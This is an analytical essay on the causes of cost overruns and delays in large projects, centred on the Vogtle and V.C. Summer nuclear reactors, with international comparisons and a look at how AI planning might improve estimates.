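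More detailed analysis of the project itself might also help, though the two camps disagree. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui expected estimates to improve with building information modelling, in which designers share a digital model of the structure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the technique had existed for 25 years with generally disappointing results, and compared detailed estimating to trying to beat a casino by studying how gambling works. That comparison goes too far because, unlike a gambler studying a fair roulette wheel, an estimator can find information that improves the prediction, such as drainage missing from the drawings.

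A sponsor who gains from a low cost estimate can ignore a better forecast. With abundant AI planning, the sponsor could commission fifty forecasts and publish the lowest. Auditors and journalists could also produce forecasts cheaply, which would make deception easier to expose. But someone would still need the power to reject the project or make the sponsor pay for the overrun. Forster reports that Britain has moved in this direction by making local authorities bear more of the risk on local transport projects.

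If the technical account is right, AI could do more to improve the work itself. It could finish more of the design before approval, which could prevent some of the later changes and rework. It couldn't prevent political changes to the project during construction, such as a minister's decision to add a station.

More accurate estimates would reduce overruns, but AI planning would also let people draw up many more proposals. Eliasson and Fosgerau found that overruns grow as governments choose a smaller share of proposals, and proved that this stricter selection raises the average value of the chosen projects. AI could therefore lead to better projects with larger overruns.

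Honest forecasts might sometimes speed up construction, since a crew with an impossible deadline may start before the drawings are ready and have to redo the work. The builders of the Vogtle nuclear plant in the US state of Georgia worked to unrealistic schedules. But a better forecast can also stop a project. If the tram line would bring benefits worth $2.5 billion, it looks worthwhile at the original estimate of $2.0 billion. The mean uplift raises that estimate to $2.77 billion, so the city should probably cancel the line, which would free money and workers for other projects.

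## What delayed the Vogtle and V.C. Summer reactors?

In the late 2000s, the owners of two American nuclear power stations, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, each decided to add two AP1000s, which are large Westinghouse reactors. Vogtle's new reactors, Units 3 and 4, started commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned theirs half-built in July 2017.

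The Vogtle project is unusually well documented. Georgia Power, which owns 45.7 percent of the new reactors, has to persuade the state's Public Service Commission that its costs are reasonable before it can pass them on to customers. The commission's staff therefore hired independent engineers to monitor the project. One of them, William Jacobs, had worked on the construction and start-up of seven nuclear plants. He started on Vogtle in 2009 and testified about it roughly twice a year.

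### Promises and results

The table below shows how the plan for Vogtle changed. Most of it comes from two sources. The *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023) is by the Vogtle Monitoring Group, a second team that the staff hired in 2018. The *Direct Testimony of Steven D. Roetger, William R. Jacobs, Jr., Ph.D* (2021) is testimony that Jacobs gave with Roetger, the commission's lead analyst. The dates in the 2016 schedule come from ENR.

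| Plan | Unit 3 opens | Unit 4 opens | Construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 contract | April 2016 | April 2017 | about $10 billion |
| January 2016 schedule | June 2019 | June 2020 | – |
| January 2018 approval | November 2021 | November 2022 | $17.1 billion |
| Late 2021 forecast | September 2022 | June 2023 | $19.5 billion |
| Result | July 2023 | April 2024 | about $21 billion |

These figures exclude interest and other financing costs, which grow with every year of delay. From 2018 on, they also exclude $3.68 billion that Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, paid under a guarantee. Adding that payment back brings the final cost to nearly $25 billion, about two and a half times the original figure.

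Most published totals are higher. Georgia approved the project in 2009 expecting it to cost $14 billion, and later estimates passed $30 billion, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Vogtle Unit 3 Has Started Commercial Operations. What's Next for the AP1000?* Homeland Security News Wire's *The Significance of the Vogtle Nuclear Plant* (2026) gives a range of $30 billion to $36 billion. These totals probably include financing, since construction alone cost much less at both dates.

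V.C. Summer began with a cost estimate and schedule similar to Vogtle's. It was expected to cost $9.8 billion without financing, and its reactors were due to open in 2016 and 2018. The owners had spent $9 billion when they stopped construction.

### Building before the design was ready

In November 2026, Matt Bowen and Rama Ponangi of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy published a study of Jacobs's testimony. According to nuclear-news' *Insights into Construction Delays at the Vogtle Nuclear Plant* (2026), which reposted their summary, Jacobs identified three primary sources of delay:

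- The project had no realistic, achievable schedule.
- The companies involved failed to meet the quality requirements of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.
- Westinghouse had not finished enough of the design when the project started, and the design changed during construction.

Jacobs followed the project from the beginning, but he worked for staff whose job was to challenge Georgia Power's costs, so we might expect him to stress mistakes the companies could have avoided. The US Department of Energy gave a similar list in 2023 and added poor risk assessment and a shortage of experienced workers, though its analysts may have relied partly on the same testimony.

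The first problem was the design. EcoPortal's *Nuevo informe de Columbia analiza las dificultades que retrasaron la ampliación* (2026) quotes Bowen and Ponangi as saying that the design went through more than 12,000 changes while crews were building Vogtle Units 3 and 4. If an engineer moves a wall by ten centimetres, someone may have to redraw the pipes that pass through it, reorder the brackets and send a crew back to drill new holes.

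Some changes also needed approval from the regulator, the NRC, because it had certified a particular design. The NRC approved nearly 200 licence amendments during construction and start-up, according to its release *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026). Trouble of this kind began soon after crews started laying reinforcing bars under Unit 3 in February 2012. By March, the NRC was already ruling on the builders' design for the bars, as World Nuclear News' *Vogtle making good progress despite delay* reported.

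Westinghouse was also stretched because it was trying to support eight of the first AP1000s at once, four in the United States and four in China. Builders had little room to improvise, because engineers had originally designed the reactor's central buildings for a 600-megawatt plant, then fitted a plant of about 1,100 megawatts into the same space. The Vogtle Monitoring Group thought the tight space was a reason to settle the route of every cable tray in those buildings before construction.

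V.C. Summer had the same problem. The engineering company Bechtel assessed the project and found that parts of the plant design were still unfinished in September 2015, the year before the first reactor was supposed to open.

Part of the design was late for a reason outside Westinghouse's control. In 2009, the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. Westinghouse had to change the AP1000's shield building, the thick outer structure around the reactor, and the NRC didn't approve the amended design until December 2011. Georgia Power blamed the late approval when it moved the opening dates of Vogtle's two new reactors from April 2016 and April 2017 to November of those years.

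Adams, an advocate for nuclear power, argued in *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays* that this midstream change was a one-time event, so the two projects shouldn't count as evidence that the nuclear industry can't keep to a schedule. The change directly accounts for seven months of a delay of more than seven years. It probably added more than that indirectly, by holding up the detailed drawings, but it can hardly explain why electricians were still redoing cables a decade later.

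The regulator also caused some friction. In a review of lessons from the project, NRC staff found their inspection requirements too prescriptive, because inspectors could not easily adjust when the builders rescheduled work. But Jacobs blamed the companies for the quality problems. Many of the failures he and his colleagues described, such as missing records, would be failures under almost any standard, although defenders of the industry could argue that the companies might have met a less stringent one.

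### The module factory

The AP1000 was supposed to benefit from modular construction. Workers at a factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, would weld together large sections of wall and floor, and crews at Vogtle and V.C. Summer would join the sections on site. The largest were 69 feet long and weighed up to 44 tons, according to ENR's *Lax controls let welders cheat qualifications tests*.

The factory had no experience of nuclear-grade manufacturing. It delivered too few sections, many of poor quality, and in 2013 Vogtle's owners ordered it to stop work temporarily. According to the article, some of its welders had cheated on their qualification tests.

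The delays count against the view that modular designs are quick to build, although the Lake Charles factory had little chance to make the same sections repeatedly. Between 2007 and 2009, American power companies applied for licences to build seven pairs of AP1000s, and early cost estimates assumed that the projects would share the cost of the factory. Companies began suspending or withdrawing their applications in 2013, and by August 2017 Vogtle was the only project left. The sections were also much harder to replace than solar panels, and a faulty 44-ton wall section can hold up everything that crews planned to build around it.

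### The bankruptcy

At the end of September 2016, five months after Unit 3 should have opened, the monitors estimated that construction was roughly 36 percent complete. Westinghouse and its partners had agreed to a largely fixed price, so they bore most of the extra cost. They had already asked the owners for roughly $1 billion to cover earlier delays, according to Fox Business' *Delays pile on, cost pressure intensifies for Southern Co.'s new nuclear plant*.

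Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the owners of V.C. Summer cancelled their reactors four months later. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took over management of Vogtle, and Bechtel took charge of construction.

Westinghouse's bankruptcy resulted mainly from the earlier delays, but it also caused new ones. The module factory closed. Southern Nuclear inherited incomplete quality records, as well as parts that had sat in the warehouse for years, often without proper maintenance. The Vogtle Monitoring Group suspected that Westinghouse had slowed its engineering work as it ran out of money.

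### How an impossible schedule slowed the work

A schedule like the one for the pump house lists tasks, their durations and the links between them. A "resource-loaded" schedule also lists the workers and money that each task needs. If three tasks in the same week each need 40 electricians and the site has 80, the schedule shows the shortage in advance.

Vogtle never had such a schedule for the whole project. ENR's *Plant Vogtle Construction* reports that Jacobs complained in about 2014 that the builders hadn't given him critical schedule information, and ENR's *Plan to accelerate Georgia nuclear power project failed badly* reports the same gap in 2017. Southern Nuclear then entered only construction workers' hours, in broad summary, and nothing for engineering, purchasing or testing.

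Its April 2019 plan also relied on assumptions that its own data contradicted. The planners allowed for no rework, although more than 60 percent of component tests were failing. Donald Grace, the Vogtle Monitoring Group's vice president of engineering, found in *Direct Testimony of Don Grace* (2019) that the planners expected crews to install most kinds of pipe and cable faster than they had so far. His group later judged that the plan had no chance of success.

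At Vogtle, a bad forecast also damaged the work, whereas in earlier sections it mostly made a project look late. To meet milestones, Southern Nuclear started testing equipment before crews had finished installing everything around it. Electricians would normally pull a whole bundle of cables through a tray at once, but here they pulled a single cable to one pump so the pump could be tested. When they came back with the other cables, they often damaged the first one and had to break open seals that another crew had completed.

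Managers also split up unfinished systems so that they could hand over some parts for testing. The number of systems and part-systems in Unit 3 grew from 105 to 151. The June 2018 plan called for 94 handovers by March 2020, but crews had completed only 17 by then (Grace 2020, *Direct Testimony of Donald N. Grace P.E.*).

The worst trouble came from inspections. Safety rules for nuclear plants require a minimum separation between backup circuits, so that one fire can't disable both. Southern Nuclear counted electrical work as complete before inspectors had checked it. Inspectors then found many cables and trays in the wrong place, some covered by later work. By March 2022, the backlog of incomplete electrical inspection reports had grown from about 20,000 to more than 25,000. Jacobs told the commission that crews should have completed these records as they did the work, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution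 reported.

American reactors typically take six months to get from the start of hot functional testing, a trial of the plant at operating temperature without fuel, to the start of fuel loading. Vogtle Unit 3 took 18 months. From early 2021 to early 2022, the owners spent roughly $2.4 billion on Vogtle's two new units, but the estimated cost of the remaining work stayed at $2.7 billion. Over the same period, the company's figure for overall progress rose from 91 to 96 percent.

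The time lost to the bad schedule is harder to estimate. In June 2018, the Vogtle Monitoring Group estimated that, on a schedule with a reasonable margin, the reactors would open in about March 2023 and March 2024. Unit 3 opened four months later than its estimated date and Unit 4 one month later. Georgia Power's highest estimate of the pandemic delay was also four months. On these figures, mismanagement after 2018 added about $4 billion to the cost but may have delayed the reactors little beyond the dates a realistic planner already expected.

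The monitors disagree and say the shortcuts lengthened the project. They may still be right. Their 2018 forecast relied partly on how fast the crews were already working under an impossible plan, so a well-run site might have beaten March 2023. Unit 4 offers some support for this, since Southern Nuclear corrected many of the bad practices there and the unit opened 9 months after Unit 3 instead of the planned 12.

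### Slow crews, failed tests and the pandemic

Vogtle's managers measured productivity with a cost performance index:

index = hours spent ÷ hours the plan allowed for the completed work

The index is the hours spent divided by the hours planned, so a value above 1 means the work took longer than planned, although many other projects use the inverse. In March 2020, the cumulative index was 1.35 for Vogtle Unit 3 and 1.32 for Unit 4, so work planned to take 100 hours took about 135 at Unit 3. For pulling cable in Unit 3, the weekly index averaged 3.87 over roughly the previous year.

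These figures don't prove that the workers were slow, because part of the poor score comes from the plan. If planners assume that a crew can install 20 metres of pipe a day and it has never managed more than 15, the index will be at least 1.33 even if the crew works as well as before.

The crews did lose a lot of time, though. Southern Nuclear wanted to keep 13 weeks of work ready for them, with drawings and materials in hand, but never had more than three to six weeks' worth. It kept hiring anyway, and the monitors saw idle workers whenever they walked round the site. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that Georgia Power had blacked out the figures for idle time in earlier public testimony. Absenteeism was four times the industry norm, and crowding slowed those who did come to work. At the same time, the project was short of qualified people. Power Magazine reported that labour shortages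 were the project's biggest challenge when Grace testified in November 2018.

Then much of the equipment failed its tests. In 2020, Grace put the failure rate for components at roughly 80 percent, at least four times what he would have expected. He couldn't yet tell whether the manufacturers had made faulty parts or the testers had tested good parts incorrectly. His group later suggested that years of poor storage might be to blame. Some damage was avoidable. ENR's *Vogtle Monitors* reports that workers had harmed finished systems by using unauthorised test methods.

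The pandemic made absenteeism and staffing worse, but Georgia Power's own upper estimate of four months is small beside the seven years.

### The warnings

The owners heard about most of these problems early. Jacobs told the commission about construction problems in December 2011, before the NRC had licensed the reactors. Many had persisted despite repeated attempts to fix them, according to *Electric customers beware* (2011), a release from NC WARN, a campaign group opposed to the project. When the official opening dates were December 2017 and December 2018, Jacobs and Roetger predicted further delay, as Power Magazine's *Construction Monitor* reported. The builders later added 18 months to the schedule. From the sixth twice-yearly review onwards, the commission's staff said every time that the schedules were unachievable.

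At V.C. Summer, Bechtel reported its findings in February 2016. The owners carried on for another 17 months.

Southern Nuclear justified its impossible plans by estimating that delay cost about $100 million a month, which made some inefficiency acceptable in return for speed. The company called the April 2019 plan a strategy and said it would keep using it even if it looked unachievable. This approach had apparently worked at its existing reactors, which it shuts down periodically to refuel. If a shutdown planned for four weeks takes eight, the company loses a month. But refuelling crews work on systems that have run together for years, while the crews at Vogtle were still finding out whether their systems worked.

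Low estimates also helped keep the project going. After the bankruptcy, the commission had to decide whether to finish the reactors, and at later reviews the company compared the cost of the remaining work with the full cost of a new gas plant. This comparison rightly ignored money already spent, but it made the decision depend heavily on an honest estimate of the remaining cost. The Vogtle Monitoring Group thought that Georgia Power's parent company was determined to finish, and that its estimates were probably biased downwards as a result.

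Nobody else had the data to make a detailed estimate. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers ran a probabilistic risk analysis and concluded that the result should fall within the company's range, but it used the company's data and assumptions without checking them independently. The final cost and both opening dates turned out worse than the company's worst case.

### Which kinds of cause?

| Cause | Main kinds |
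|---|---|
| Unfinished design | Reasoning, incentive, information |
| Aircraft-impact rule and late approval | Authority, reasoning |
| Poor modules from Lake Charles | Information, incentive |
| Skipped inspections and misplaced cables | Incentive, reasoning |
| Incomplete and unachievable schedule | Incentive, reasoning |
| Westinghouse's bankruptcy | Incentive |
| Low productivity | Reasoning, physical |
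| Failed tests | Information, reasoning |
| Pandemic | Physical |

Several of these assignments are debatable. The unfinished design seems only partly a reasoning cause. Finishing drawings is engineering thought, but somebody also chose to start building without them, under a contract that already promised an opening date. Some of the 12,000 changes would probably have happened anyway, because an engineer can't always set the position of a bracket until a supplier has built the pump it supports.

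The aircraft rule was a regulatory cause of delay because only the NRC could impose it or approve the new shield building design. But the redesign itself was ordinary engineering, and faster engineers could have submitted it sooner.

I would attribute the choice of an inexperienced factory more to missing information than to bad reasoning, because the United States had built no new reactors for decades and some factory had to be the first to learn. Its managers could have discovered the factory's weaknesses on a few trial sections, but they would still have had to weld and inspect those sections. Incentives explain the cheating on welding tests.

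Low productivity reflects shortages of both experienced nuclear electricians and work packages. A site can't quickly produce experienced electricians, so their scarcity physically limits its capacity. The lack of work packages was a planning failure that left even the good electricians waiting.

Only a test could show that a particular valve didn't work. But if the valve had seized because nobody looked after it in the warehouse, better planning could have prevented the fault.

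The schedule is the most doubtful case. Incentive comes first in that row because Southern Nuclear kept its own opening dates, although in 2018 a small team with limited data took about three months to produce dates that proved nearly right. A lack of reasoning seems a natural explanation too, since assigning workers and money to more than 60,000 tasks is tedious desk work, but the company already had state-of-the-art scheduling software and used only part of what it could do.

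## Why were the same reactor designs built faster in some countries?

Vogtle alone can't show whether the trouble lay in the AP1000 design, American industry or the project's managers. But Chinese companies built the same reactor, and utilities in Finland, France, China and Britain chose the EPR, another large reactor, designed by French and German companies. Concrete hardens at the same rate in all these countries, so most of the difference between two builds of one design should come from people, suppliers and rules.

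The table below draws mainly on two studies. Folz investigated the delays at Flamanville at the request of EDF, the French utility building the reactor, in *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (2019). Spangler, Qin and colleagues compared AP1000 schedules in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (2025), a study for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Their cost totals for Vogtle mix dollars of different years and are higher than those based on the Georgia monitors' reports. Construction time is conventionally measured from the first concrete of the reactor's base slab to commercial operation. The CAP1000 is China's own version of the AP1000, and the CAP1400 is a larger version.

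| Reactors | First concrete | Planned opening | Opening | Years | Cost, planned and latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland (EPR) | Oct 2005 | 2009 | Apr 2023 | 17.5 | €3bn; about three times as much |
| Flamanville 3, France (EPR) | Dec 2007 | June 2012 | Dec 2025 (full power) | 18 | €3.3bn; €12.4bn (2019 estimate) |
| Taishan 1–2, China (EPR) | Oct 2009, Apr 2010 | 2014 | Dec 2018, Sept 2019 | 9.2, 9.4 | RMB 60bn; RMB 95bn |
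| Hinkley Point C 1, Britain (EPR) | Dec 2018 | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) | 11 or more | £18bn; £35bn (both units) |
| Sanmen 1–2 and Haiyang 1–2, China (AP1000) | Apr 2009 to June 2010 | 2014–2016 | Sept 2018 to Jan 2019 | 8.6–9.4 | Sanmen: RMB 32bn; RMB 50bn |
| Vogtle 3–4, US (AP1000) | Mar and Nov 2013 | 2016–2017 | July 2023, Apr 2024 | 10.3, 10.4 | about $14bn; about $35bn |
| Shidao Bay II-1, China (CAP1400) | June 2019 | Feb 2024 | autumn 2024 (on the grid) | 5.3 | RMB 45bn for two units; final cost unpublished |
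| Nine later units, China (CAP1000) | 2022–2025 | 2027–2029 | under construction | about 4.7 (planned) | Lianjiang 1–2: RMB 38bn planned |

China's first four AP1000s took roughly nine years each, about a year less than Vogtle. Among the EPRs, Taishan took about half as long as Flamanville, a much wider gap.

### Flamanville 3

EDF had no immediate need for another power station when it decided to build Flamanville 3. In December 2003, the French company Areva and its German partner Siemens had won the Finnish contract for Olkiluoto by promising an EPR in 48 months for €3 billion. EDF feared that the Finnish regulator alone would settle the details of the design, and that Areva's ready-made plants would undercut its own exports. It therefore hurried to start an EPR in France.

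Crews poured the first concrete in December 2007, and EDF announced that the reactor would open in June 2012, after 54 months. That was implausible given how long EDF's earlier reactors had taken. Paluel 1, the first of an earlier French series, took 100 months. Civaux 2, EDF's most recent reactor, took 98 months just to reach fuel loading. Folz called the 54 months unrealistic at best. But even a 100-month schedule would have had the reactor opening in 2016, so bad forecasting explains less than half of the delay.

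The design was far from ready when construction began. Managers expected engineers to have completed 2 million of a planned 5 million hours of work, or 40 percent, by first concrete. The total eventually passed 20 million hours, which suggests that engineers had done only about a tenth of the work by then. They later made about 4,500 changes, and contractors had to rework equipment they had already installed.

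The early mistakes were fairly basic. Builders left reinforcing ties out of the base slab, and inspectors noticed late. EDF specified a flatness for the slab and the steel liner that nobody could achieve, and a second contractor had to repair bad welds in pipes passing through the liner. These two problems together caused about 11 months of delay. The welds on the brackets holding up the main overhead crane passed inspection but turned out to have many defects. Replacing the brackets took more than a year.

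The reactor vessel's steel caused a slower problem. In 2006, a forge at Le Creusot made the vessel's domed lid, which weighed over 100 tonnes. New French rules required proof of the steel's quality, but nobody can fully test such a piece without destroying it. Areva and the regulator discussed the problem until 2011, when they agreed to test samples from a similar dome. Areva kept working on the lid in the meantime. When the tests revealed patches with too much carbon in late 2014, the vessel was already in the reactor building. Engineers ran about 1,700 tests and measurements on three sacrificial domes before the regulator accepted the vessel in 2017. The regulator approved the lid only until 2024, so EDF ordered a new one.

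The most damaging welds were on the main steam pipes. EDF's safety case assumed that these pipes were made well enough to rule out a break, but the welds, made between 2013 and 2016, fell short of that standard. EDF told the French nuclear regulator, ASN, early in 2017. ASN blamed poorly qualified welding processes, a lack of expertise and EDF's weak monitoring of its contractors. Eight of the welds were inside the walls of the containment building and hard to reach. EDF first argued for leaving them alone, then proposed repairing them after the reactor had opened. ASN rejected both proposals and ruled in June 2019 that EDF must repair the welds before the reactor opened. Fuel loading then slipped from late 2019 to late 2022. If EDF had begun the repairs in 2017, it might have saved up to two years.

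Folz also found that the project had no full-time director until 2015 and no schedule shared with its contractors. As at Vogtle, managers under pressure to show progress started work wherever they could. The reactor reached full power on 14 December 2025, according to EDF's *2025 Year results* (2026).

### The other EPRs

Folz found that little of the experience from Olkiluoto, in Finland, reached Flamanville, although Olkiluoto had a two-year lead and EDF and Areva used a joint engineering company to pass on the lessons. Areva was also competing with EDF for exports, and it moved many of its engineers to Finland.

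Taishan started later than either and benefited from both. Folz, who visited the plant, gave several more reasons for its better result. Its managers were on site from start to finish, with engineers nearby, so they could make decisions quickly. The site had plenty of room, whereas Flamanville's was squeezed between a cliff and two operating reactors. Building two units together also helped, because crews could replace a part that arrived damaged for the first unit with the same part from the second. Most important in the long run, China had been building reactors continuously for about twenty years and had several other sites under way, so it had a growing supply of qualified welders. France had started its previous reactor 16 years before Flamanville, and many of its specialists had retired.

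All this still left Taishan five years late, so practised builders didn't make a new design easy.

Hinkley Point C will be the fifth and sixth EPRs, and its builders could study all the earlier ones, but the project is still late and over budget. In 2016, EDF expected the station to cost £18 billion and to start in 2025, Space War reported. In February 2026, EDF's *2025 annual results* (2026) put the cost at £35 billion in 2015 prices and moved the first unit's start from 2029 to 2030. That is almost £49 billion in today's money, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Digital Look's *EDF reports lower earnings after fresh Hinkley Point impairment*. Another year's delay would add £1 billion in 2015 prices.

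EDF blamed the latest delay on "electromechanical work", which means installing pipes, cables and equipment. The first unit's concrete structures were almost 95 percent complete. Installation teams had doubled their pace in the last quarter of 2025, but EDF still thought 2030 was more reasonable than 2029. EDF's explanation identifies the slow work but not the cause. The crews may lack practice, or they may be waiting for drawings and parts, as crews often were at Vogtle.

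### First-of-a-kind cost and learning

A first-of-a-kind project is the first built to its design, in its country or by its workforce. Its owners pay for things later projects can reuse, such as finished drawings, approved suppliers and a licence. They also pay for mistakes nobody has made before. Spangler and colleagues separate these costs from those of building the first plant in a long time, after welders have retired and factories have closed. Vogtle's owners paid both kinds of cost, while Taishan's paid mainly those of a new design.

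Economists often describe learning with a simple curve:

cost of unit n = cost of the first unit × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)

Here r is the learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time the number of units built doubles. If r is 10 percent and the first unit costs $100, the second costs $90, the fourth $81 and the eighth about $73.

Spangler and colleagues expect American costs to fall much faster. Their starting point is Vogtle at about $14,400 per kilowatt of capacity in 2024 dollars, excluding interest and the effects of the pandemic and Westinghouse's bankruptcy. In their moderate scenario, the next three two-unit plants look like this:

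| Plant | Cost per kilowatt | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $10,000 | 7 years |
| Third | $7,800 | 6 years |
| Fourth | $6,200 | 5.5 years |

The cost falls by 31 percent at the first doubling and 38 percent at the second. Most of the fall comes from not repeating Vogtle's failures. By the tenth plant, the cost is 64 percent lower. Less rework accounts for 35 of those percentage points, better labour productivity for 16, and experience and standardisation for 13.

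These figures are partly assumptions. The researchers adjusted their model until it reproduced Vogtle, and took its learning rates from earlier American experience. They also say they want to change the narrative about nuclear costs, and they warn investors not to rely on the projections. The savings depend on building without long gaps between projects.

Evidence from Vogtle is mixed. According to the US Department of Energy, Unit 4 cost about 20 percent less than Unit 3. But Spangler and colleagues found that the time between milestones did not consistently shorten, perhaps because the same crews served both units and trouble at one delayed the other.

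### How China got faster

China started building its first four AP1000s within 14 months of one another. The last took only ten months less than the first, because all four ran into the same problems. For example, engineers had to redesign and retest the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water, and they learned little more from having four reactors waiting for pumps than they would have from one. Builders learn more from a second unit if they start it after finding out what went wrong with the first.

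The second series began after the builders had solved those problems. The first four reactors took an average of 1,249 days from first concrete to installation of the reactor vessel, while the CAP1000s that had reached that stage took an average of 547. Across the milestones reached by mid-2025, the time from first concrete was about 48 percent shorter for the CAP1000s.

That result covers only the structural work. No CAP1000 had gone beyond placing the top of the containment building, and the first series had spent roughly half its construction time after that point, on installation and testing. Shidao Bay's first CAP1400 offers a fuller comparison, because it was connected to the grid. That took 1,961 days, 39 percent less than the first series' average of 3,205. It was also the first of its kind, so a new design doesn't have to take nine years if its builders have recently finished a similar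 one.

However, the 5.3 years at Shidao Bay exclude everything before first concrete. The project suffered early delays after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and engineers may have used the time to complete more of the design. An owner who waits for finished drawings before pouring concrete looks faster by this measure than one who starts early, even if both plants take equally long from the decision to build to completion.

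Spangler and colleagues credit China's improvement to several changes that happened together. The CAP1000 has simpler civil works and fewer problems fitting its large prefabricated sections together, and more than 80 percent of its content is Chinese, which reduces the wait for imports. State-owned companies passed on what they had learned from the first series. China also had nine CAP1000s under construction and more than 60 planned. We can't tell from the study how many months each change saved.

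### What differs between countries?

Orders matter partly because they pay for workers to gain experience. At Flamanville, some contractors refused to hire or invest as much as EDF wanted because they expected no more reactor orders. A Chinese supplier that trained a hundred welders could expect to use them again. Financing also favoured China. Its state-backed programme continued through early overruns, whereas the owners of V.C. Summer abandoned the project after Westinghouse went bankrupt.

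Regulation explains less of the difference in AP1000 construction times than one might expect. China's first four AP1000 reactors kept the original design, without the American aircraft-impact changes, and still took nine years to build. This is further evidence against Adams's explanation of the American delays. But China also had regulatory delays, because its safety standards changed after Fukushima.

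The cost gap is much larger than the gap in time. Excluding interest, Sanmen cost about $2,440 per kilowatt and Vogtle about $11,000. Cheap labour explains part of this, but Chinese costs are hard to check, and Spangler and colleagues found no published final figure for Haiyang or Shidao Bay. Published claims can also be badly wrong. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Taishan opened "on time and on budget", but Folz found that it took 110 months instead of 52 and went about 60 percent over budget. Opening dates are harder to hide than costs, so the comparison of construction times is more reliable.

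### Knowledge or practice?

Abundant AI planning could have supplied much of what Flamanville lacked when construction began. Completing drawings, checking that crews could build from them, and comparing Flamanville's planned 54 months with Paluel's 100 are all desk work. AI could also have studied every record from Olkiluoto if Areva had agreed to share them with a competitor.

Finding the carbon in the vessel's lid required cutting up a similar dome, however good the analysis. But a good planner could have asked for that test in 2007, before Areva had finished the lid, and perhaps found the problem several years earlier. Better planning could also have brought forward the physical tests that the pumps for the Chinese AP1000s needed, but it could not have replaced them.

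AI could write better welding procedures and help train beginners, but welders learn by welding, so beginners would still need months of practice and supervised work before working on a main steam pipe. Skilled robots could change this, but they go beyond planning. Factories and inspectors need practice too. Hinkley's builders inherited a design that others had already built, yet they expect to take at least twice as long as the experienced builders of the CAP1400, which was a new design. The projects also differ in their rules and reactor designs, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits with recent practice mattering more than access to finished drawings.

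By a rough estimate from the Idaho model, AI planning that prevented between half and all of the rework would give the first plant 27 to 55 percent of the savings that otherwise take ten plants to achieve. The lower end is more plausible, since some rework comes from bad welds and faulty parts rather than bad drawings. Most of the productivity gain would still come only after crews gained experience. Even with experienced crews and a finished design, China plans to spend about 4.7 years on each CAP1000, more than the 3.5 years that engineers expected for the AP1000 in 2006, before anyone had built one.

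## How did rules changed during construction raise nuclear costs?

American nuclear plants begun in 1974–75 cost nearly four times as much per kilowatt of capacity, after inflation, as those begun in 1966–67. Many people blame regulatory ratcheting, the steady tightening of safety requirements, including for plants already under construction. A stricter rule can make any new plant more expensive, but it usually adds more to the cost of a half-built one, because crews have to undo finished work first.

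### One new rule at a half-built plant

In the late 1970s, American plants had to restrain their pipes against earthquakes, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Builders replaced simple supports costing several hundred dollars each with "snubbers", which contain shock absorbers and cost many thousands of dollars.

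In a hypothetical case, such a rule arrives when a plant is half built, its owners have spent $1 billion, and crews have installed 1,000 simple supports.

1. Engineers recalculate how each pipe would move in an earthquake and redraw the supports.
2. Some of the heavier snubbers need stronger anchors, and others need the space where a cable tray hangs, so more engineers revise the drawings for the walls and trays.
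3. Crews remove the old supports and some of the trays, drill into hardened concrete and install the new parts.
4. Electricians who were about to pull cable through those trays have to wait, or start elsewhere and come back.
5. Inspectors check the work and its records against the new rule.
6. The owners pay interest on the $1 billion throughout.

At $10,000 each, the snubbers cost $10 million. If the change delays the plant by six months and the owners borrow at 10 percent, they pay about $50 million in extra interest. If the pipes aren't on the critical path, the plant may open on time, in which case the owners would pay only for the parts and labour.

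Interest can make a late plant look worse for customers than it is. Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, pointed out that at 10 percent interest, paying $3.3 billion for a plant next year is no worse than paying $3.0 billion today. Researchers therefore often compare overnight costs, which exclude interest as if the plant had been built in a single night. But a year's delay still matters for industrial growth, because factories can't use the plant's electricity until it is finished.

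A delay also gives more new rules time to arrive. Suppose a plant would take 5 years under fixed rules, but two new rules arrive each year and each adds three months. Every year of construction then adds half a year of extra work:

total time = 5 + 0.5 × total time

The solution is 10 years. With four such rules a year, the owners would never finish.

Because of this feedback, faster planning can shorten a project by more than the time it saves directly. If better planning cut the original 5 years to 4, the total would fall from 10 years to 8. If engineers instead handled each new rule so quickly that it added only a month and a half, the total would fall to about 6.7 years.

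### Before and after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with more inspections, new training requirements and changes to control rooms and cooling systems.

*Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the Washington think tank AEI, cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus. In that study, reactors under construction at the time of the accident that opened afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

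These figures probably overstate the effect of the accident, because many plants still unfinished in 1979 were already in trouble and costs had been rising for more than a decade. The table below shows results for 75 plants from a 1986 study by the US Energy Information Administration, *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*. Costs are overnight costs per kilowatt in 1982 dollars. Eight plants in the last two rows were only about 90 percent complete, so their results are partly forecasts.

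| Construction start | Plants | Cost, estimated and actual | Months, estimated and actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298; $623 | 52; 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361; $1,062 | 55; 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404; $1,407 | 59; 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594; $1,891 | 65; 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615; $2,346 | 68; 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794; $2,132 | 74; 112 |

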